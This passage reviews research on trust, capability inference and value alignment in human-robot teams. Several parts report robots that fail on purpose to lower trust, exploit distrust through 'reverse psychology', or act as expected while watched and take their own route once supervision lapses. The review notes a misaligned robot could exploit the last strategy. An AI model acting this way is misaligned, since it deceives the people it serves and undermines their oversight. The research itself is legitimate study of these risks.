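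The robot can also act to change what the person knows. For example, it can use "teaching" actions, in which it tries something it can't do and fails, so that she stops leaving that job to it. Such a demonstration gets no shopping done, but it can still be worthwhile because the reward includes a term for calibration. In the trust model of Chen and colleagues, the robot also sometimes fails on purpose to adjust the person's trust. They found that maximising trust doesn't always give the best team performance.

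A robot that deliberately fails is being honest if it really can't lift a bottle and tries in order to show its partner that. But if it can lift the bottle and drops it to lower its partner's confidence in it, it misleads its partner about its ability, even if the team does better as a result.

The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for states where a person's next action will reveal their goal. It scores each state it can reach by adding up how much the person's predicted next actions differ between every pair of candidate goals, then weighs that score against progress on the task. When the dish could be a salad or a stew, for example, the robot fetches the other ingredients and leaves the kale for the person, who must put it in either the bowl or the pan.

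Where the person puts the kale shows which dish she wants only if she can put it in either the pan or the bowl. The researchers assume that the person and the robot can both carry out every step of all 30 recipes. If the pan were too heavy for her to use, she might put the kale in the bowl for now, and the robot would mistakenly start making a salad.

### Shopping with a Fetch robot

The group tested the TICC-POMDP in simulation and then with people. In simulation, they compared it with POMCP, a standard planner that evaluates actions by simulating many random continuations, run without the capability models. According to the group's published code, clear-nus' *TICC-MCP*, the version with five kinds of item had a simulated person who succeeded with them 0%, 100%, 10%, 0% and 100% of the time, and a robot that succeeded 100%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 10% of the time.

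So one partner could always get each item, and the other rarely or never could. The fourth item, which the simulated person could never get, has no value on one of the lists. If she doesn't pick it up, she may be following that list, or she may want the item and be unable to get it. This set-up fairly tests whether the planner can use knowledge of abilities, but it also makes that knowledge about as valuable as it could be. The knowledge would presumably help less if the partners had similar abilities.

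In the experiment with people, 28 participants did a shopping task with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The researchers excluded four participants and compared the rewards the teams earned, as well as the participants' trust in the robot. *Getting to Know One Another* reports that the method improved team performance in simulation and with people.

The main claim is about performance, and trust is harder to use as a measure of success here. If the robot has shown its human partner that it can't pick up bottles, her trust in it for bottles should fall, while her trust in it for boxes may rise. Her overall trust score could stay the same even though her judgement of the robot had become much more accurate. A better test would be to have her predict whether the robot will succeed with each item. With 24 people in the analysis, a modest effect on trust would also be easy to miss.

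### Do people revise their trust by counting?

The model assumes that the person updates her opinion of the robot roughly as a statistician would, by counting successes and failures. If she has seen nine successes and one failure, she expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time. After one more failure, she expects it to succeed 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, cite earlier research on automated alarms and decision aids in which trust dropped sharply once people noticed a mistake. If that also holds for robots, a single teaching failure could reduce trust far more than the planner expects, and the person might stop giving the robot jobs it does well. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by learning from data how trust changes.

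The online experiment by Xie and colleagues, from the same university, supports another part of the model. In it, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets or to take over. Taking over lost them points. The drone was either highly capable or not, and its choices were either risky or cautious. Half of the participants were told that another person was flying it, but software always made its choices.

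Participants could partly distinguish a drone's ability from its intention. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones 0.52 for ability and the less capable ones 0.29. They rated the risk-seeking drones 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 0.42. These judgements also carried over separately to new tasks. Opinions of a drone's ability changed less when the next task needed the same skill, and opinions of its attitude to risk changed less when the next task involved a similar gamble.

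The cautious, less capable drone was the hardest type to recognise. Of the participants who thought a person was flying it, only 25% identified it correctly, while 52.5% mistook it for a cautious, capable one. Of those who thought it was a robot, 52.5% identified it correctly and 22.5% made the same mistake. Xie and colleagues point out that a cautious drone picks easier locations and so succeeds more often. A robot that attempts only tasks it is likely to complete can likewise appear more capable than it is, even if nobody intended this.

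Participants' decisions to leave the drone in control depended on both its perceived intention and its perceived ability. When Xie and colleagues compared statistical models of these decisions, leaving out intention worsened the fit about twice as much as leaving out ability. Participants responded to whether the drone's intention suited them. People who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought liked risk too, while cautious people were less willing to. A model with only the overall trust score fitted nearly as badly as the one without intention. These are correlations with participants' own ratings, and nobody was near a real drone, but they fit the view that one trust score is not enough.

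They also point to a gap in the TICC-POMDP, which models the person's doubts about what the robot can do but not about what it wants. Its robot exists to help with her list, so she never has to wonder whether it left the jar because it was trying to finish early. For a robot with its own goals, the model would need another hidden variable for what she thinks the robot wants.

### Fixed goals and costly planning

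The robot chooses among goals listed in advance. The published simulations use between two and ten shopping lists. If the person wants something that isn't on any of them, the robot can only settle on the list that fits best, and it may attribute the mismatch to her abilities. The model also assumes that she won't change her mind halfway through. Later methods have started to relax these assumptions. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) mentions one that adapts to changing goals and another that infers open-ended goals from actions and language. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a program that smooths its guesses about the operator's intent over time, which prevents false switches but can delay its response to a real change. The program's confidence in its ability to help also varied between phases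 of a task, whereas the TICC-POMDP gives each action a fixed success rate.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly even with fixed goals. With ten lists and five items that the person either can or can't get, there are 10 × 2⁵ = 320 combinations of goal and ability. Including whether she thinks the robot can get each item raises the number to 10,240. The TICC-POMDP also allows probabilities between 0 and 1, rather than only "can" or "can't", which makes the problem larger still. The planner therefore samples possible futures, and the published simulations use 5,000 to 50,000 samples for at most five kinds of item.

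Later papers have extended the problem more than they have tested this model. Tisnikar and colleagues treat the goal as known and infer only what the partner can do. Their program simulates the work under many possible sets of abilities and keeps those whose results resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, its estimates were almost perfect after five tasks.

The program did much worse with people. Fifteen participants played 225 rounds of a cooking game in which some actions were blocked, and the first version of the program got 46% to 75% of the ten abilities wrong, depending on which actions were blocked. It assumed people would follow one particular plan, but they had their own ways of cooking. A second version, which compared their play with many plausible plans, reduced the error to between 27% and 39%. In two of the three conditions, this was barely better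 than assuming that participants could do everything. Participants in those conditions lacked three of the ten abilities, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them, while the second version got 29% and 27% wrong.

Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict what the partner will do, and they leave the task of inferring both abilities and preferences to future work. In the *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) challenge, a helper must infer a partner's goal and physical limits, but the partner is a simulated agent standing in for a person.

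In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate a helper that watches two robots carry an object and has to work out which movements one of them can't make. The other robot often compensates, so the limitation doesn't show in the result, but it does show in how the compensating robot moves. In the supermarket, this would mean watching the person shop with a friend and noticing that the friend always does the reaching.

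## Searching a town for threats under two objectives

In the shopping task, the robot had no aims of its own. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Shi, Joseph Lyons and Jessie Yang gave a robot its own priorities and tested whether people trust it more if it adopts their priorities instead.

Participants played a soldier in a simulated town, searching one site after another for gunmen. A drone scans each site and reports the chance of a threat. A recommender program, which the researchers call the robot, then advises the soldier to go straight in or to deploy an armoured robot for protection. Going straight in is quick, but the soldier loses health if there is a gunman inside. The armoured robot prevents injury but takes time to arrive. The soldier makes the final decision.

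### Same odds, different answers

The person and the robot each score an outcome by adding up the health lost and the time lost, each multiplied by a weight. The two weights sum to 1, so a single number, the health weight w, describes a person's priorities. For a simulation of the same task, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the cost of an injury at 10 units of health and the cost of protection at 10 units of time. If the chance of a gunman is 60%, going in unprotected costs an expected 6 units of health. Protection is the better choice when

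6w > 10(1 − w), which means w > 0.625

For a person with a health weight of 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for going in and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for protection, so she wants protection. For a robot with a health weight of 0.5, the penalties are 3 and 5, so it recommends going in. They agree about the odds and neither has made a mistake, so this is a conflict of goals.

Different weights don't always lead to conflict. With these costs, a robot at 0.5 never gains by recommending protection, because even a certain injury would count no more than the delay. A person at 0.2 would also go in without protection everywhere, so she and the robot never disagree, although their weights differ by 0.3, the same gap as between 0.5 and 0.8.

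The person with a weight of 0.8 wants protection whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. In the simulation, scans usually put that chance near 90% at sites with a threat and near 10% elsewhere, so she disagrees with the robot at almost every site that has a threat. This helps explain the simulation's main result, that mismatched weights did little damage to trust when threats were rare but a lot when they were common.

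### How trust changes after each site

The robot chooses its recommendations with a trust-aware Markov decision process, which plans a series of actions while tracking the person's trust. Like the shopping model, it counts good experiences (α) and bad ones (β), and average trust is α / (α + β). This way of tracking trust comes from Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020).

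After each site, the program increases α if the recommended action turned out at least as well for the person as the alternative, judged by her own weights, and increases β otherwise. If α and β both start at 2 and each update adds 1, trust starts at 0.5. Suppose the robot advises the person at 0.8 to go in. If there is a gunman, her trust falls to 2/5, or 0.4. If the site is empty, it rises to 3/5, or 0.6.

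The same advice can succeed for one person and fail for another, unlike picking up an object in the table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues. If the robot recommends protection and there is a gunman, the person at 0.8 has accepted a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 8, while a person at 0.2 has accepted a loss of 8 to avoid a loss of 2.

Luck also affects the result, because protection always wastes time at an empty site. At a site with a 30% chance of a gunman, the person at 0.8 should still prefer protection, since going in without it carries an expected loss of 2.4, compared with a loss of 2 for using it. Yet a robot that recommends protection there will "fail" seven times out of ten. In the simulation, a very cautious robot could lose the trust of an equally cautious person this way.

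Real people also seem to judge advice by its results. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people each searched 100 houses. Their trust in the robot tended to rise when its advice brought an immediate benefit and fall when it didn't. The model's predictions of trust were off by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were least accurate for a group whose trust swung rapidly. Another group trusted the robot little throughout.

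To plan ahead, the robot must also predict how the person will respond to its advice. In the model, she follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise she decides for herself and usually picks the option that is better by her own weights. She makes fewer mistakes as the difference between the options grows.

### What a refusal reveals

The robot can't observe the person's weights directly, so it estimates them with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method works out which reward function would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. After each choice, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible health weights and takes the average weight as its estimate.

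In this invented example, the robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights and recommends entering a site with a 60% chance of a gunman. The example uses the simulation's costs and error rate.

| | Probability of 0.2 | Probability of 0.5 | Probability of 0.8 | Estimated health weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her choice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| She takes protection anyway | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
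| She goes in, and her trust is 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| She goes in, and her trust is 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

After one refusal, the estimate is well above 0.625, so a robot that adopted it would recommend protection at the next similar site. The robot learns less when she follows its advice, and even less if she trusts it a lot, since she may be going in only because the robot recommended it. If she trusted the robot completely, it would learn nothing about her priorities from her obedience.

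In the table-turning model, a refusal changed only the robot's estimate of how willing the person was to adapt. Here, it changes the robot's estimate of what the outcome is worth to her, which is fairer to someone with a good reason to refuse. But the program can still get her reason wrong. If she takes protection because she saw something move at a window, the program infers that she cares more about health in general and applies this at later sites. It also assumes that her weights never change, although a soldier running out of time might sensibly take more risks. In the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), Bhat says that the group wants to remove this assumption next.

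### Three robots and two experiments

Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the robot:

- The non-learner assumes that the person's weights are the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict her trust and choices, but continues to pursue its own priorities.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and adopts them.

The 54 participants were all students at the University of Michigan. Each completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each version, and the researchers varied the order. Meeting a gunman without protection reduced health by 5 points, and deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Participants rated their trust after every site. The researchers measured actual performance by combining the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities the participant had stated before the mission.

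The first experiment had 30 participants, and the robot started with an estimate of their weights calculated from people's choices in the researchers' 2022 study. The second had 24 participants, and the robot started by treating every health weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, informed start** | | | |
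| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Actual performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2, uninformed start** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
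| Actual performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In the first experiment, adopting the participants' weights brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely on the adaptive robot less than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). In the second experiment, the adaptive robot did significantly better than the other two robots on trust, agreement and intended reliance. Participants also felt they had performed better with it and found it less frustrating.

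Their actual performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the University of Michigan article says that team performance improved. The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues, which reports the second experiment again, suggests that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same whichever robot advised them. If so, the adaptive robot mostly recommended what they would have done anyway.

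A robot's misjudgement of its partner can affect results in other tasks. An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that teams earned less and completed fewer tasks when the robot misjudged the person's attitude to risk. The researchers created that attitude by telling some participants that a large penalty was likely and others that a small one was unlikely. The two groups may therefore have differed more in their beliefs about the odds than in what they cared about.

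### Why adapting helped only once

Bhat and Shi attribute the first result to the quality of the informed estimate. It came from people much like the participants, most of whom cared more about health than time, so the adaptive robot had little left to learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that people intended to rely on the adaptive robot less because even small adjustments made it harder to predict, but they did not test this.

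The starting estimate seems to have affected the other two robots as well. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report with 12 participants, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) also used the uninformed estimate to set the fixed weights of the non-adaptive robots. If they did the same in the second experiment, both of those robots had a health weight of about 0.5 while advising people who mostly put health first. With the costs from the simulation, that weight would never favor recommending protection.

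On this reading, the first experiment compared adaptation with a good default, and the second with a bad one. People also trusted the non-learning robot with the good default more (0.73 on average, in the first experiment) than the robot that adapted from scratch (0.65, in the second). These were different groups of people and nobody tested the difference, but it suggests that adaptation mainly made up for a poor starting point.

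Neither experiment shows that adapting to each person works better than using one setting that suits most people. Most participants favoured health, and Bhat and Shi acknowledge that this concern dominates in their scenario. Adapting to these participants would usually have meant recommending protection more often, so a robot that was simply more cautious with everyone might have pleased them just as much. To test whether adapting to individuals adds anything, researchers would need a group in which many people would rather save time.

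The non-adaptive learner also estimated its partner's priorities, but this earned it almost no extra trust in the second experiment. Participants couldn't tell that it had learned anything about them, because it gave recommendations without explaining its aims. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) offer a 13-item questionnaire that could help to study this. It separately measures how well people think an AI understands their values and how much they think its actions reflect them. They developed it with 607 users and confirmed its structure with another 259.

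### Was the extra trust deserved?

Low trust in the non-adaptive robots may have been well calibrated. A robot that keeps advising people to take risks they don't want to take is less useful to them, even if its calculations are accurate. In the second experiment, participants' choices matched the non-learner's advice at 70% of sites and the adaptive robot's at 89%, so they at least placed more trust in the robot whose advice better matched their choices. But agreement is a poor measure of good advice, because people are more likely to follow a robot they trust.

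A better check would compare each participant's trust with how often the recommended action had turned out better by her own weights. The program already estimates this after every site to update its model of trust. Bhat and Shi compare only the levels of trust, so their results can't show whether people trusted the adaptive robot too much, too little or about the right amount.

A robot that can predict trust may also be able to exploit it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that assumes a distrustful person will do the opposite of what it recommends. The robot sometimes lowered the person's trust on purpose so that it could get one action by recommending the other. To prevent this, they proposed rewarding the robot for gaining trust.

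The 12-participant report says that the newer model, in which a distrustful person makes up her own mind, avoids this kind of manipulation as long as her values match the robot's. The remaining concern is the non-adaptive learner, which can predict what advice will win the person's trust and whose own objective gives it an incentive to get her to follow it later. The experiments give no sign that it succeeded, since trust in it stayed low in the second experiment.

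In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) design a robot to build trust and then use it. Their simulated robot runs errands, such as fetching coffee, for a supervisor whose map differs from its own. While trust is low, the robot takes the route the supervisor expects, even if it is longer. Once trust is high and the supervisor is less likely to be watching, the robot takes the shortest route on its own map.

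Seventy-nine people played the supervisor. The strategy reduced the combined penalty for the robot's routes and the supervisor's watching, compared with always taking the expected route. With the strategy, trust ended at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took its own route. The analysis leaves out anyone who watched the robot in three or fewer of the ten rounds, and these may have been the people who trusted it most.

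This is harmless if the robot and its supervisor both want the coffee delivered and the robot's map is correct, two conditions that Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. They note that a robot unsure of its model should avoid building complete trust. A robot whose aims differed from its supervisor's could use the same strategy to behave well on small errands and then do as it liked on an important one.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) looks for a compromise between trust and influence when an automated car needs to merge in front of a driver who may not want to let it in. One version of the car's controller focuses on trust, another focuses on influencing the driver, and a third adjusts the balance between them. The researchers tested all three with people in a driving simulator. They expected the third to influence drivers as much as it needed to without making them less comfortable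 or less trusting.

### Negotiating or just giving in

The adaptive robot changes how it ranks its goals in response to what its partner does, so it loosely fits the definition of goal negotiation. But it is closer to giving in than to negotiating, because only the robot's priorities change. The person never finds out that it started with different ones, and it doesn't tell her how many minutes her caution adds to the search.

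A robot that adopts a person's priorities can still disagree with her choices. In the experiments, the robot had some information about where threats were likely that the participant lacked. Suppose the drone reports a 20% chance of a gunman, and a person with a health weight of 0.8 therefore plans to go in without protection. If the robot's extra information raises the chance to 40%, a robot using her weights will recommend protection because that better serves her priorities. Her trust matters because she can't check the robot's information.

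The robot loses nothing by giving up its own weights if 0.5 was just a default setting. But if a commander chose 0.5 because the town has to be clear by nightfall, the robot gives up something that mattered to the commander. The 2024 chapter acknowledges that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task and proposes looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. The University of Michigan article gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance of pain against recovery. If the robot fully adopted the patient's dislike of pain, it would prescribe gentle exercises and recovery would be slow, even for a patient who would later have been glad to be pushed harder.

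People may not want an adviser that simply agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values but justified it with a competing value. Another argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third fitted the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

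In 40% of choices about whom to ask for advice, participants picked the adviser that shared only their reasons, more often than either of the others. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched both. The advisers were software, the tasks were hypothetical, and researchers used a questionnaire to determine which option "fitted" each person. Still, many people seem to value advice that is based on what they care about but leads to a conclusion they might not have reached themselves.

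Talking about values may influence people's choices less. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose words to describe pictures while two robot heads gave their opinions. One robot had related other pictures to human experience, such as being looked after by a parent, while the other had commented only on how those pictures looked. Participants could tell the robots apart and rated the first as more loyal, but they showed no clear preference for its opinions when choosing words.

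Sharing someone's values also doesn't give an adviser permission to act for them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about which one to let act for them.

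## Scouts that learn a commander's priorities and explain their own choices

The robot that advised the soldier learned her priorities but never told her what it had learned, so she could only guess from its next recommendation. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that trust in robots should rest on two-way communication, in which the robot interprets people's actions accurately and makes its own intentions and goals clear to them. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a game in which they could measure both.

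### One commander and three scouts

The Scout Exploration Game runs in a web browser. A participant plays a commander with three simulated robot scouts, which have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The contents of a tile stay hidden until a scout comes close. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold bricks. They can't do all of this at once, since every detour for gold takes time.

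Only the commander knows how much each goal counts. Before the game starts, she receives four percentages that add up to 100. Yuan and colleagues used seven such sets: four with one dominant goal, two with two equally important goals, and one that gives weight to everything except gold. The scouts start by assuming that each goal counts for 25%. In *Communicative Learning* (2022), a dissertation that covers the same game, Yuan adds that the commander can't change the percentages and that they determine each goal's weight in the overall score.

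The commander therefore knows what a good journey is but can't explore the terrain or steer. The scouts can do both, but they can't tell a good journey from a bad one. In each round of communication, every scout proposes a route, the commander accepts or rejects each proposal, and the scouts use her decisions to update their estimate of her priorities. A scout whose route she accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows, and the others make a new plan from the updated estimate. They can't propose again in the same round, because she could then steer them by rejecting routes until she got the one she wanted.

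### What a rejection tells the scouts

Write θ for the scouts' current estimate of the four weights, and dᵢ for the difference that scout i's route would make to each of the four goals, compared with leaving it out. The program assumes that the commander accepts the route with probability

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₁ θ·dᵢ))

Here θ·dᵢ is the sum of each weight times the matching difference, and β₁ sets how reliably she accepts good routes and rejects bad ones. If the gains and losses cancel out, the probability is 0.5. Once she has answered, the program calculates a correction

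g = β₁ Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ) dᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. An answer that the program already expected contributes little to g.

The program also assumes that she is trying to teach the scouts. She could have answered the three proposals in eight different ways, and a helpful teacher would tend to choose the combination that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation: someone who likes "warm" coffee presumably doesn't like it hot, or they would have said "hot". The program works out the average correction ḡ over all eight combinations, giving more weight to those that a helpful teacher would be more likely to choose. The full update is

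new θ = θ + ηg + 2β₂η²(g − ḡ)

where η is the size of the learning step and β₂ sets how strongly the program expects her to teach. Working out ḡ would require her true weights, which the scouts don't have, so the program uses θ + ηg in their place. It then adjusts the result, if necessary, so that no weight is negative and they all sum to 1.

In an invented first round, scout 1 proposes leaving a suspicious device alone to save time. Scout 2 proposes investigating a device and leaving part of the map unexplored. Scout 3 proposes collecting gold instead of investigating a device. Each proposed route gains one unit on one goal and loses one on another, so with equal weights the program assigns each proposal a 0.5 probability of being accepted. The commander cares mostly about devices, so she accepts only the second proposal. With β₁ = 1, g is 1.5 for devices and −0.5 for each of the other goals.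 The table uses η = 0.1 and β₂ = 5.

| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's weights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scouts' estimate before the round | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the correction ηg | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the full update | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With these settings, nearly half of the change comes from the assumption that she is teaching. This speeds up learning if she is teaching, but the program infers too much from her answers if she judged each route on its merits or clicked "reject" because she misread the map.

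### Choosing an explanation for a particular listener

The scouts propose the routes that are best according to their current estimate of the commander's priorities, so the proposals already show her something about that estimate. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see that the scouts have misjudged her. The scouts would learn faster by proposing the routes they were least sure about, since her answers to those would be the most informative. Yuan and colleagues rejected this method because such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and hide their current estimate.

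Some of the same researchers had earlier built a robot that decides when to explain itself to its partner in an online cooking game (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020, *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). The robot works out the fastest plan for both partners, then estimates from the user's movements which plan the user is following. If the probability that they have the same plan falls below a threshold, the robot states its own current goal and the one it expects the user to pursue.

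Suppose the robot's plan has the user fetch a plate first, but she may intend to start with the lettuce. The robot considers both plans equally likely. She then moves in a way that fits the lettuce plan four times better, so the probability of the plate plan falls to 0.2 and the robot explains its plan. The program assumes the explanation has some effect and, in this invented case, doubles the weight of the plate plan. If her next movement fits the plate plan four times better, its probability rises to 0.67 and the robot doesn't need to explain again. If she continues towards the lettuce, it drops to 0.11. If she takes the lettuce whatever the robot tells her, the robot makes a new plan around that.

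In the user study, the explanations significantly improved teamwork and people's opinion of the robot. Gao and colleagues name three possible reasons for a mismatch: the user wants something else, gets a step wrong, or doesn't know what an action requires. But the program doesn't distinguish between them when it decides to explain, because the evidence is too ambiguous. It treats the robot's plan as correct, so a cook with a different goal gets the same coaching as one who has made a mistake.

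The planner supplies the content of the scouts' explanations, such as what a route gains and the scouts' current estimate of what the commander values. A second program chooses the form from a set of templates, some of which mention alternatives. After each round, the commander rates how satisfied she was with the proposals and explanations. The second program feeds these ratings into a hidden Markov model, which estimates the kinds of explanation she finds useful, since these change over time and can't be observed directly. The program also shortens messages she has already seen. It thus predicts which explanation she will say helps her most, which is slightly different from predicting how each explanation will change her picture of the scouts' priorities.

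### What the commanders and the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being among the top 1% for saving time. The third also saw a full explanation of the route's drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities were changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so an explanation could help them only by leading the commander to give better answers.

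The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Four goals make six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
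| Scouts' estimate against the true priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order, calculated from τ | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Commanders got better at stating the scouts' estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point in the game when their answers settled | – | 75% | 50% |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts' estimates settled quickly, after about a quarter of the game (roughly four rounds of communication). With proposals alone, though, they settled not far above chance. Explanations clearly helped, but the difference between brief and full ones wasn't significant. τ also doesn't measure how large the weights are. In the worked round, the scouts already rank devices first at a weight of 0.40, but that is still far from 0.70 and could lead them to choose a different route.

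The commanders also regularly set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts believed. Commanders who got no explanations were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning. Those who got full explanations were more accurate than both other groups from the middle of the game onward.

Part of this improvement may have come from commanders assuming that the scouts had understood them and entering their own percentages. As the scouts learn, their estimate approaches the commander's real priorities, so this guess becomes more accurate. It works less well without explanations, because the scouts learn less. But it doesn't easily explain why commanders given full explanations guessed better than those given brief ones, since the scouts in those two groups learned about equally well. Full explanations do seem to show people what the scouts believe, but they took the commanders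 almost ten extra minutes and didn't measurably improve their answers to the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have been overloaded, or that accepting and rejecting three routes conveys too little information for a deeper understanding to help.

The way the researchers selected the final sample is a weakness. Of the 148 participants who passed the attention checks, they removed 13 as outliers, which left exactly 45 in each group. They identified outliers by alignment score, the outcome they were testing, and seven of the 13 came from the full-explanation group. Removing extreme scores makes the remaining ones look more consistent and the differences between groups more certain. The researchers also left for future work the question of whether better alignment improves performance in the game.

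### Clearer aims, but no more trust

The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust, which the researchers measured by asking commanders how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. This is a little worrying, because scouts that had received explanation-guided feedback understood their commander better, and commanders should have trusted them more if trust depended on how well the scouts served them. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so commanders had little reason to doubt them with or without explanations.

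*The Journey or the Destination* (2024) supports that reading, because the robot in this experiment did do something unexpected. Trust fell when a robot with low transparency deviated, but stayed stable when the robot was highly transparent. However, explanations failed to raise trust when a robot entered someone's personal space. Stable trust is also good only if the deviation served the person's goals.

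In a smaller experiment, 36 people did household tasks with an agent through three different interfaces, and they were more likely to collaborate when they understood what it intended to do. The researchers concluded that clear intentions can also bring trust to an appropriate level, but higher trust alone wouldn't show that, because it could be overtrust. In another experiment, 60 people played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, half of them with an agent that shared its intentions. Those players trusted their agent more and left more of the work to it, but this seemed to have little to do with how well the team performed.

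### When the teacher can't see what the robot believes

The scouts' learning rule assumes that the commander knows their current estimate, because she needs to know it to choose the answers that would best correct it. The experiment suggests that commanders who received no explanations didn't know the estimate. Li, Shi and colleagues address this problem in a more general setting in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

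They start from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, again written θ. The robot assigns a probability to each possible θ and updates these probabilities based on what the person does. Because both benefit if the robot learns quickly, the person may do better to choose an action that reveals her preference than one that just gets the next bit of work done.

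Earlier versions with a person who teaches the robot assumed that she could read its beliefs directly. Li and colleagues instead give her an estimate of those beliefs. A particle filter maintains 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each round, it updates every guess as the robot would update its beliefs, gives more weight to guesses that better fit the robot's latest action, and draws a new set of 100 from them. In a kitchen, she might see the robot fetch lettuce and infer that it expects a salad. If she wants soup, she would pick up a potato before the onion, because the onion could go into either dish.

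She chooses imperfectly, picking each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected long-term reward and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Her choices also depend on what she thinks the robot believes, so the robot would need to know this to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Because it doesn't know, the program uses the robot's actual beliefs instead, assuming that her estimate will eventually match them. The robot's own reasoning therefore omits the uncertainty that the paper adds on the person's side.

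In simulations of choosing ingredients and moving around a grid, the robot aligned more closely with the simulated person's preferences than it did under three existing methods. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger ingredient tasks. In a further test that varied β, the person acted so randomly at 0.5 that the beliefs never settled. At 1, 5 and 10, her estimate matched the robot's beliefs after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. Yet the robot learned her preferences better at 5 than at 10. Li and colleagues infer that a highly rational person takes fewer actions that the robot can learn from. They also conclude that she can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about her preferences.

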